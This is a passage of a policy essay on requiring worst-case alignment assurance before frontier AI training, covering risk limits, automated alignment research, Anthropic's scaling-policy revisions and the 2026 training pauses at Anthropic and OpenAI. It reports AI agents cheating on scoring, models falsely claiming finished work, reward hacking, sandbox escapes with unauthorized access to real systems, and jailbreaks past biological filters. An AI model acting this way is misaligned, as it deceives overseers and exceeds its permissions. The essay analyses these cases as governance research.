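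Governments may also leave the grey zone sooner for some risks than for others. The Washington Free Beacon reports that in the summer of 2026 Donald Trump moved from a hands-off approach to limiting the release of frontier models because of their cybersecurity capabilities. Testers can demonstrate that a model can break into a computer, but they have no comparable way to demonstrate that it has a hidden aim, so a government might act against misuse years before it acted against misalignment.

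### What other industries accept

No aircraft or power station meets a worst-case standard. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for certifying airliners sets a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of sudden death that people near a plant already face from other accidents. Both agencies accept a low level of risk. Airlines and nuclear power would not exist if the agencies had required manufacturers to rule out catastrophe in every situation.

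Karnofsky would also avoid standards this strict because he wants safety policies to reduce risk as much as possible for each unit of "business pain". He expects employees who think a requirement is unreasonable to satisfy its wording but neglect its purpose, and thinks they may come to resent safety work in general. He allows that the calculation might change if there were broad political will to treat AI like nuclear power and slow it down as much as safety required.

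Supporters of the requirement can reply that the worst outcomes in aviation and AI are very different. After a crash, investigators can find the cause and airlines can fix every other aircraft of the same type, so each accident makes flying safer. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that this kind of correction may not be available for alignment, because developers cannot safely put an advanced system where it could do serious harm and see whether it does. If their safety assessment is too optimistic, they may deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake.

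This is a strong argument for a stricter limit than aviation's, but it does not follow that the limit must be zero. Suppose airlines fly 50 million hours a year and each catastrophic failure kills 200 people. At one failure per billion hours, the expected toll is ten deaths a year. A catastrophe that killed all eight billion people would have the same expected toll if its annual probability were about one in 800 million.

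The limit is much looser, about 800,000 times the one based on aviation, if it accounts for the benefits of AI. Using Carlsmith's estimate of the other existential risks that safe superintelligence might remove, it could be worth accepting up to a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe to avoid a year's delay. Engineers can't settle which limit to use, because the choice depends on how likely AI is to bring such benefits and how much people value them.

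Someone would still have to show that a system met the chosen figure. Aircraft engineers can build their estimates from the measured failure rates of parts, but AI researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what it implies about the new system. Bowkis and colleagues warn that the overall estimate can be badly wrong even if every individual result is correct, because the results may share an assumption.

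Suppose three tests each catch nine out of ten deceptive systems and never fail an honest one. A system that was equally likely to be deceptive or honest passes all three. If the tests are independent, the chance that it is deceptive is now about 0.1 percent. But suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the tests share a flaw that lets every deceptive system through. The chance that this system is deceptive is then nearly 5 percent, and more tests with the same flaw would barely reduce that chance.

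A quantified limit would therefore shorten the halt only if researchers could justify risk estimates that low. They might manage this for a limit of 0.1 percent long before they could provide worst-case assurance. For a limit of one in 800 million, the two standards may differ little in practice.

### Whether alignment research needs stronger models

Researchers may have to study the systems that the rule forbids. Belrose argues that engineers almost never get a complex system right on the first try, so they need to repeatedly observe and correct its behavior. A pause in 2023 would have limited researchers to models no more powerful than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well.

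Belrose draws her historical evidence from the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general-purpose system to experiment on and produced mostly theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. She says that MIRI has admitted its efforts from this period failed, and that many researchers now see Stuart Russell's main approach as irrelevant to modern AI. She expects a pause to bring those conditions back and plausible mistakes to become orthodoxy, because nobody could run the experiments that would refute them.

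The comparison exaggerates what a halt would do now. Researchers who had to stop at the line would still have every model below it, including many far more capable than anything available in 2020. But some problems, such as awareness of being tested, become serious only in capable models. Researchers with nothing better than GPT-4 would have had much less of that awareness to study.

Karnofsky has come to a similar view of the timing. In a comment on his 2026 post, he says that a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at roughly the point where Anthropic's original policy implied a pause. He says the earlier pause would have lost many opportunities for alignment research and prevented almost no additional catastrophic risk. In hindsight, we can resolve his earlier doubt about models slightly larger than those of 2023, but the same doubt remains about the next models.

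PauseAI answers with a principle it attributes to Russell, that someone facing an uncertain deadline should act as if it will come as early as possible. This works if stopping early does little harm. But if stopping early prevents the research needed to make later systems safe, acting on the earliest deadline could leave the world less prepared for a later one.

Belrose also doubts that hidden aims are likely enough to justify such a strict rule. Developers can read and change everything inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. The standard training method, gradient descent, adjusts the network's parameters in whatever direction improves its score. She thinks gradient descent is almost impossible to trick, because a secret plan to harm people would not improve the score and training favors simpler solutions.

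That argument gives a reason to expect good results from training but does not rule out bad ones. If a hidden aim and an honest one lead to the same behavior during training, they get the same score, and the outcome depends on which is simpler for the network to learn. Nobody has shown that the honest aim is always simpler. The sandbox escapes of 2026 also suggest that training leaves more unwanted behavior in place than Belrose expected.

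More capable models could also help by doing alignment research themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this with agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery of users' false beliefs and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents read the existing research, proposed ways to train a small open-weight model, and shared their results. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents could work for up to 48 hours.

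Each method's score was the share of the gap it closed between a model's original result and a perfect one. For example, training that raises a model's honesty from 60 to 90 percent of cases closes three quarters of the gap. The researchers ran three to five tests for each failure and combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall, however well it did on the others.

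Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that AI agents reduced all ten alignment failures, closing between 26 and 96 percent of the gap. For every failure, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly worked in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior.

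The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas. The comparison favored the agents, because each person had up to eight hours to produce an idea and could not revise it after seeing the results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. More surprisingly, starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their performance. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the people, so developers could afford a lot of this research.

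One experiment gives direct evidence on whether models below the line could help align models above it. Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix the ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before it had received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. But the two models scored 156 and 158 on the capability index the researchers used, so the experiment provides little evidence about aligning a much stronger system. Sonnet 5 also optimized its methods against the same kind of simulated audit that produced the final score.

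These results support Belrose's objection to a pause in 2023, because nobody could have run this study with GPT-4. They are much weaker support for objecting to a halt in 2026. Opus 4.8 already existed, and in the main experiments it worked on models with only a few billion parameters, so a ban on building anything more capable than Opus 4.8 would not have prevented the research.

The agents also fell far short of worst-case assurance. If a model deceives people in half of all test cases, closing 96 percent of the gap still leaves it deceiving them in 2 percent. The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, a qualification missing from the team's blog post, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to optimize when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. The researchers did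 not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

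Automated research could mislead people even if no agent intended to deceive them. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish tasks with a clear test of success from those on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Deciding what a collection of experiments implies about a future system is a task of the second kind. If developers train agents to win human approval on such tasks, the mistakes that remain will be the ones people are least likely to notice. Copies of the same model may also repeat one another's mistakes. The resulting safety assessment could look convincing but be badly wrong.

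Current models already have related problems. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5, in 29 percent of samples, falsely claimed to have finished. Reviewers can catch many such errors today, but they would find it harder to tell whether an agent had really solved a problem that no human has solved.

The two papers are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose failures that benchmarks could measure partly because Bowkis and colleagues had warned about research that people cannot check. Automated researchers are promising where someone can measure success, but nobody can yet measure it for most of worst-case assurance. Formal proof may be a partial exception, since a computer can check a proof regardless of who wrote it, though people would still have to judge the proof's world model and specification.

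PauseAI accepts that researchers may need to learn from larger systems and proposes a way to approve certain training runs if developers can assure their safety. Under a worst-case requirement, this is circular, because researchers might need the larger system to develop a method for assuring its safety, but could not build the system until they had that method. If they never find one, PauseAI's fallback is to use other technologies to make people more intelligent.

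Regulators could avoid this circularity by accepting weaker evidence for contained research systems and requiring worst-case assurance only for wider use. They would then rely on containment, which failed at OpenAI in July 2026. They would also have to stop companies from describing ordinary product development as safety research. Belrose expects government approval to slow safety work substantially, much as she thinks the FDA slows medical research. The harm from that delay depends on how much of the necessary research requires systems above the line, which researchers still dispute.

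### A standard that nobody ever meets

If researchers never find a way to provide worst-case assurance, the requirement becomes a permanent ban on advanced general-purpose AI, even if legislators wanted only a delay. PauseAI says development should resume when it becomes possible to build "provably safe AI", which may never happen. Belrose refers readers to Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, for the fuller case that a pause could become indefinite and lead to global tyranny.

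Some temporary restrictions on technology end quickly, while others become permanent. In 1974, biologists voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then resumed soon afterward under rules that matched the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany ordered a three-month shutdown of its oldest nuclear reactors and never restarted them. The biologists could meet their standard partly because it allowed some risk. AI developers could not meet a worst-case requirement until someone made a breakthrough.

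The longer a halt lasts, the harder it is to enforce. Belrose cites a trend of computing power per dollar doubling every two and a half years. If that continued alongside the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms that Scher and colleagues cited, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in five years and $1,000 in ten.

A halt would slow these trends, especially if it covered chips and algorithms as PauseAI proposes, so the real decline would probably be less steep. Even so, inspectors who can now focus on a few large data centers might eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. This is why Belrose opposes even a pause that every country joins. She believes the global institutions needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny, which she considers an existential catastrophe in itself.

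PauseAI expects that non-state groups could not secretly gather the resources to train human-level AI until at least a decade after the largest companies could. If it is right, enforcement could remain fairly limited for some years. But the requirement has no time limit, and if a method of meeting it had a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, there would be about a 35 percent chance that none had arrived after ten years. Governments would then have to choose between much more intrusive enforcement and abandoning the requirement.

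Lifting the halt could also be dangerous. At the rate Belrose cites, hardware becomes 16 times more cost-effective in ten years and 256 times in twenty. If a government lifted the halt suddenly, developers could use all of that improvement at once. Capabilities might then jump, leaving researchers little time to notice and correct problems. Belrose considers such jumps the main source of catastrophic misalignment risk.

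PauseAI replies that nobody should lift the pause before they know how to build safe AI, including AI that runs on better hardware. This is a good answer if the pause ends because researchers have met the standard, but not if it ends because voters are tired of it or a rival country has broken the agreement. People who expect the standard to be impossible to meet therefore have to consider what happens when the rule collapses, as well as while it holds.

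The longer a pause lasted, the more benefits the world would lose, such as new medicines and greater wealth. PauseAI acknowledges the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that fear of AI could become excessive and make its development taboo. The world might then miss the benefits permanently and face other existential risks without AI's help. PauseAI would limit the ban to the largest general models, which would preserve many useful systems. It would also state in advance what would end the ban, but this is reassuring only to people who think the condition can be met.

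The same concern came up among people deciding whether to sign the Statement on Superintelligence. Some would not support a permanent ban, or think one is impossible, and *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* discusses their worry about allying themselves with people who want one. The Statement allows development to resume, but its supporters may disagree about whether it ever will.

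Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* calls the proposed ban both futile and potentially dangerous. A ban with no effect could not do much harm, so these criticisms seem to conflict unless they apply to different outcomes, as they do in Belrose's argument. She thinks governments will probably fail to agree on a global pause, and that partial pauses would then help less careful developers. She also thinks a successful global pause would be worse than no pause because of the enforcement it would require. A supporter of the requirement needs to answer both objections.

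The law could require legislators to review the rule at fixed intervals and decide whether to keep the worst-case standard, replace it with a quantified limit, or end the halt. This would prevent an impossible standard from becoming a permanent ban by default, but it would also mean that development could resume without worst-case assurance. Developers who expected the next review to loosen or end the requirement would have less reason to look for a way to meet it in the meantime.

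## Anthropic's conditional commitment, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic committed, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to stop building more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It could revise this commitment without asking a legislature. Anthropic met the requirements at the first level where they became much stricter. It then concluded that it could not meet those at higher levels without stopping, and in February 2026 it removed the commitment to stop.

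The policy aimed for acceptable risk, a lower standard than worst-case alignment assurance. But its highest requirements also looked unachievable, so its history is evidence of how a company responds to a rule it does not expect to be able to meet.

### What the first policy required

Anthropic (2023) divided models into AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. A program that only plays chess would be at ASL-1. Claude 2, Anthropic's latest model at the time, was at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own.

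At each level, Anthropic had to have containment measures in place before training or storing a model, and deployment measures before anyone used it, including its own staff. At ASL-3, containment meant that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the model's weights (its internal parameters), and that a state could do so only at significant expense. Before deployment at that level, world-class experts had to try and fail to get the model to help cause a catastrophe. If Anthropic's ability to build models outpaced its ability to provide these safeguards, it would pause.

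Anthropic planned to test a model every three months and each time its effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the amount of calculation that training would have taken without any improvement in methods. The tests were meant to give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, for example, the warning would come at 100. A model that showed no warning at 99 units would have its next test at 396, still below the danger point.

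If a test gave a warning before the next level's containment measures were ready, Anthropic would stop training while it studied the model. It could resume training if the test proved too cautious. Otherwise, it first had to define the next level and put that level's containment measures in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford such a pause.

Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. In an early sketch of the level, it suggested that stealing a model should be prohibitively costly even for a state that had help from many employees and from the model itself. Anthropic would also need an "affirmative case" that its models would not autonomously try to undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe, a requirement close to worst-case alignment assurance.

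Nobody could produce such a case in 2023. When Anthropic announced the policy, it warned that the ASL-4 measures might depend on "unsolved research problems", such as using interpretability to show that a model was unlikely to behave catastrophically. Anthropic was therefore betting that researchers would solve these problems before its models reached ASL-4.

The 2023 policy did not allow Anthropic to relax its safeguards because a competitor had weaker ones. Anthropic could imagine loosening them only in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state's reckless scaling was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version, from October 2024, was much more permissive, according to GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its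 own and would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

Even so, many people seem to have taken the promise to pause as binding, and GovAI observes that Anthropic failed to correct them. Before the revision, TIME's 2024 profile *Inside Anthropic* described the policy as a pledge not to release AIs above certain capability levels until Anthropic had developed strong enough safety measures. Seven months after the revision, the opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

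### Meeting the third level

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to trigger the ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic's evaluators thought the model might help novices build biological weapons. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said its modeling suggested that someone might be able to use Opus 4 to synthesize a virus like COVID or a more dangerous flu. Anthropic activated the protections and released the model, so the rule did not cause a halt.

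Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's later rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic would not have made its models this resistant to jailbreaks without something like the policy. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its developer has tried to block. Researchers built classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges. Other teams had to fit the classifiers into the company's products, handle complaints when they blocked harmless requests, and make sure partners who sold the models also used the classifiers. Many of these people had other priorities, and a published standard gave them a reason to cooperate.

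How much protection this provided is less clear. One commenter on the post estimated that about ten hours' work would defeat the safeguards on almost any model. The example behind the estimate involved a chemical weapon, which the ASL-3 protections did not cover. A member of the team behind the example replied that they later got past the biological filters too, in around 40 person-hours, and reported the weakness, which has since been fixed. Forty hours is not long for someone serious about building a weapon, although an attacker who has to send many suspicious requests is easier to catch.

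The security requirement was ambiguous. Some employees thought it required protection against theft by sophisticated colleagues who already had access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers an unrealistic goal in the time available. Others thought it excluded such insiders, and he thinks Anthropic probably met that lower standard even without some of its most prominent security measures. The claim that Anthropic met ASL-3 is therefore strongest for its safeguards against misuse, although the evidence for those also comes largely from the company itself.

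Anthropic had also abandoned its promise to define ASL-4 first. Obsolete found that the policy in force when Opus 4 came out included capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests the company had promised in 2023. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy on its website, but the main version history did not explicitly mention it.

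This was a small change compared with what followed, but it removed an early warning. If Anthropic had needed to write down the ASL-4 requirements before building an ASL-3 model, it might have had to face much sooner how hard they would be to meet.

### Why the higher levels looked unattainable

By early 2026, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would cross two higher thresholds within two years. The first concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The second concerned the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress, which Anthropic defined as achieving two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate in one year.

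People generally understood the policy to mean that Anthropic would then have to protect its weights from state-backed attackers, and perhaps make its models resistant to their jailbreaks. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing AI development, "potentially for years", or putting so much effort into security that the effect was similar. For example, Anthropic might have had to limit its models to a few tightly controlled uses. He did not think it would be a good idea for Anthropic alone to slow down so much, for the reasons about competitors and the grey zone given earlier.

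Karnofsky's main example is computer security. The research organization RAND has described what it would take to protect model weights from the most capable states. It concluded that its highest level of security was not currently possible and would probably require help from the national security community, but ASL-4 corresponded to the level below that. Karnofsky argues that the measures needed against the strongest attackers would be extreme and, in the near term, incompatible with running a fast-moving AI company.

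A commenter who described their security background as amateur said they had been telling Anthropic employees for years that protection against states was unachievable. The commenter said the employees dismissed this and replied that the company was on track. If that is accurate, outsiders could have predicted the commitment's failure well before Anthropic revised it. The commenter added that some people in AI safety made bad strategic decisions because they believed American companies could keep China from getting their models.

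Karnofsky is less definite about misaligned systems. He says there is very high uncertainty about how large the risk is and how to reduce it, and that some of the most important problems may not appear until systems are highly advanced. He sees a real chance that researchers will come to understand the risk very well, perhaps because AI greatly speeds up their work, but also a real chance that they will understand it too poorly to make more than "an educated guess". He therefore concludes that Anthropic cannot be confident enough to promise that it will stop.

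Anthropic's experience is therefore only indirect evidence about a requirement for worst-case alignment assurance. It shows that a company may give up a standard that would take too long to meet, even when engineers know many of the steps needed to meet it. A company seems less likely to keep a standard when nobody knows those steps, because it cannot estimate how long a halt would last.

The distant goals also did little to focus anyone's work. Karnofsky describes a choice between "Hail Marys", expensive projects that would probably fail, and ordinary improvements made in the hope that the requirements would not apply soon. He now thinks a commitment motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable, as the protections against jailbreaks were. A worst-case requirement might therefore persuade the companies it blocked that no amount of effort would be enough, rather than lead them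 to concentrate on solving alignment as hoped.

### What version 3.0 changed

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy, which removed language implying that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic also stopped specifying safeguards for levels far above its current models, so it dropped ASL-4 before fully defining it.

According to GovAI's analysis, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, the old policy would have required an affirmative case once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The case had to explain how the company had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. This was the part of the policy closest to alignment assurance. Version 3.0 replaces this requirement with a recommendation that all developers provide a "strong argument" about catastrophic harm at certain thresholds, including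 a higher one for automated research. Protection against theft by states also became a recommendation.

Anthropic retained some commitments that do not depend on its competitors. It will maintain at least the ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. It will also describe the capabilities of models that could sabotage the training or use of their successors, and how it monitors those models.

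The new policy also introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. A Roadmap lists nonbinding goals, such as starting ambitious research projects on security. A Risk Report, published every three to six months, assesses the overall risk from Anthropic's models and explains why the company decided to continue. It can cover models that only employees use. Unlike a safety case, a Risk Report does not have to show that a system meets a standard, so Anthropic could publish one concluding that the risk was high and still go ahead.

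Anthropic may still have to delay a model until stronger safeguards are ready, because it will adopt them if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. A delay when it has a clear lead resembles what Carlsmith calls burning a lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect in April, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Karnofsky says that these commitments in version 3.0 signal the company's intentions and do not robustly solve the coordination problem. He opposed a promise to pause whenever Anthropic lacked evidence that its competitors were taking a given precaution, because the company often cannot find out what they are doing.

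Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not keep the promises that apply regardless of what competitors do. Karnofsky thinks pausing unilaterally could be right in some future circumstances, which he has described in a private document, but he does not believe anyone can define them well enough to commit to pausing in them. Outsiders therefore cannot predict when Anthropic would pause.

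### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0, then came to see it more favorably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they consider the loss of the promise less serious than others do. In their view, the company had three options:

- keep the promise and actually pause, which would mean falling behind;
- keep the promise but use the exception for competitors when the time came;
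- drop the promise and explain why.

They prefer the last option because it is more honest. They argue that the second would have tempted Anthropic to claim that its own model added little to the risk other companies were already creating, even if that was false.

The new policy does not entirely remove this temptation. Anthropic can still justify a decision partly by arguing that it adds little risk, as long as its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, approve the report. Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic will mostly be "grading its own homework". The policy requires independent review of a report only if Anthropic has significantly redacted it and the model is extremely capable. Karnofsky replies that the company wants regular outside reviews as soon as possible, but that almost nobody has experience conducting them and suitable reviewers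 without conflicts of interest are hard to find.

Williams and Freund also think a public pause could have shown governments that Anthropic considered the danger serious, whereas a Risk Report with the same conclusion will attract much less attention. They worry that other companies will cite the change as a reason to weaken their own promises without publishing anything comparable. They argue that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the problem, it should campaign for regulation more actively than it has.

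### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The commenter who had warned about security accuses Anthropic of breaking its word. The commenter says employees told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to stop, and that they should hold Anthropic to its thresholds. The commenter had asked because they believed Anthropic had already broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to advance AI capabilities.

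As an example, the commenter quoted an old exchange with Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who defended scaling policies as a kind of pause. Hubinger replied that he had been correcting someone who claimed the policy did not state the conditions for a pause. The text did state them at the time, and he had not been discussing whether Anthropic might later change it. The commenter compared this to a website that tells a worried user that its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy a week later and shares them. The original statement was accurate, but the user wanted to know whether the messages would stay private.

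Karnofsky answers that Anthropic always had the power to revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might remove important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He admits that people could easily have thought the policy was a binding promise, and says Anthropic is responsible for that. But he rejects the idea that loosening a commitment is dishonorable in itself. He wants people to judge each change on its merits, and fears that companies will otherwise become afraid to admit mistakes.

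His earlier writing is consistent with this. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared companies' commitments to a "minimum viable product", an early version that a company releases to improve on. He suggested that critics worry less about a lack of rigor and more about how often companies revise their policies and whether they eventually resolve the important open questions. Anthropic does poorly on the second criterion because it removed ASL-4 without settling what the level required, which was perhaps the most important open question in its policy.

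Even the commenter exempts Karnofsky from the complaint about what Anthropic employees said. The dispute is mostly about how the policy's text differed from what people heard about it. The text allowed the change, but a promise to stop is useful to outsiders mainly if it will hold when a company has much to lose by stopping. If employees said the promise would hold then, people who relied on them have good reason to feel misled.

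Anthropic revised the policy before the higher requirements applied. Karnofsky says this was deliberate, because abandoning a commitment at the last possible moment would have shown other companies that they could discard their own commitments as soon as those became inconvenient. Because of the timing, nobody can know whether Anthropic would have stopped if one of its models had triggered the requirements under the old policy.

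### The training environments paused in 2026

Anthropic did slow parts of its work later that year, though not because a model had crossed a threshold in its policy. On July 30, it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. A contractor's test environment had mistakenly been connected to the internet. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's tests.

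In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, Anthropic said that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated tasks on which a model practices and earns rewards. The pause applied to models that Anthropic had not yet released. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) quotes a company statement that the pause was meant to allow time for real-time monitoring and stronger sandboxes. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) describes a pause in the training of unreleased models, which sounds broader than the company's own account.

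During the pause, engineers built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a training environment and modified it so that models would not learn to evade it. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments still needed human review or a better classifier.

Anthropic had reasons to worry about these environments. In February, it had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was earning rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April, it froze changes to its main set of environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. It later trained a model on 80 flawed environments to see what would happen. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems, and gave advice on building biological weapons in order to satisfy the program grading it. Anthropic's released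 models did not behave nearly as badly in the cybersecurity simulations.

The summer pause was short because ending it required building a monitor and reviewing the environments, which engineers knew how to do, rather than proving that the models were aligned. Most training resumed while Anthropic was still investigating why the models had acted as they did. In a follow-up report, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and that reliably finding the most worrying behavior remained difficult. Given these limits, a requirement for worst-case assurance would have kept the training stopped.

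### The delay to pretraining

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, quotes him as saying the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He said no particular incident had prompted the decision, and the delay would continue if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

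Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company raised the standards it had to meet before training, particularly for securing weights and improving alignment. It moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Anthropic was now slowing down for some of the security work that had seemed incompatible with its pace in February, although for weeks rather than years.

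Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Karnofsky had predicted in February that no scaling policy would lead a frontier company to slow down significantly on its own. The delay does not clearly contradict that prediction, since Anthropic did not present it as required by its policy.

Outsiders cannot easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts, and that the company alone decides when the work is good enough. According to the post, Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and it released other models in September and November as usual. The critic still believes the delay was real, because a false statement to investors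 would carry legal risk.

Anthropic's shares, which had been publicly traded for eleven days, rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Karnofsky had worried that a company that paused alone would make it easier for its rivals to raise money. The rise is only weak evidence against that concern, because a six-week delay costs a company far less than the halt he had in mind, and some funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons.

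Amodei wrote in the same essay that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", and that he believes AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei gives no argument for his belief that AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes does not, and he considers even its best practices "woefully inadequate".

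Amodei also asked for a law that would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security. The law would closely resemble the rule Anthropic set for itself in 2023, but it would bind every frontier developer, and a regulator would decide when the risk was unacceptable.

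## OpenAI's training pauses of 2026

OpenAI twice stopped training some of its most capable models in 2026, for two weeks in the summer and for 11 days from September 20. Both times it restarted after strengthening its containment and monitoring. Its own rules set a lower standard than showing that the models would behave safely in every situation.

### What the framework requires at the Critical level

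OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's conditional commitments. It covers three categories of capability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In each category, a model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat.

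A High model needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

The framework sets two conditions for continuing to develop a Critical model. First, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, a condition it could meet on paper alone. Second, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm during development, so OpenAI has to put them in place and judge that they work.

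This is much weaker than worst-case assurance. The framework's examples, which are for High models, require safeguards against "all plausible known vectors" of severe harm, which excludes any that nobody has thought of. OpenAI can argue that a model is safe by showing that it has given sufficiently few signs of deception or scheming, but a model that hid its aims well might give none. OpenAI's chief executive can also accept whatever risk remains.

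The April 2025 forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally do not state a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair, because two reviewers could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether its risk was sufficiently low. This vagueness also makes the standard easier to meet.

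The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, recommends what to do about a model. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can act without the group, but OpenAI's board can reverse the decision. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires OpenAI to first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and find that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

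When OpenAI published this version, it expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level, but it does not appear to have done so in time. In a May 2026 document about complying with new laws, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. In August, after finding that its Astra model might be Critical, the company was promising a revision. The 2025 version therefore seems to have applied to Astra, although OpenAI added new requirements as it went along.

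### The sequence of pauses

OpenAI had restricted some of its models before the August finding. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 20, 2026) disclosed that the company had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks. The model had failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests did not capture. OpenAI restored limited access after it added new tests, did more alignment work and began monitoring the model's whole course of action.

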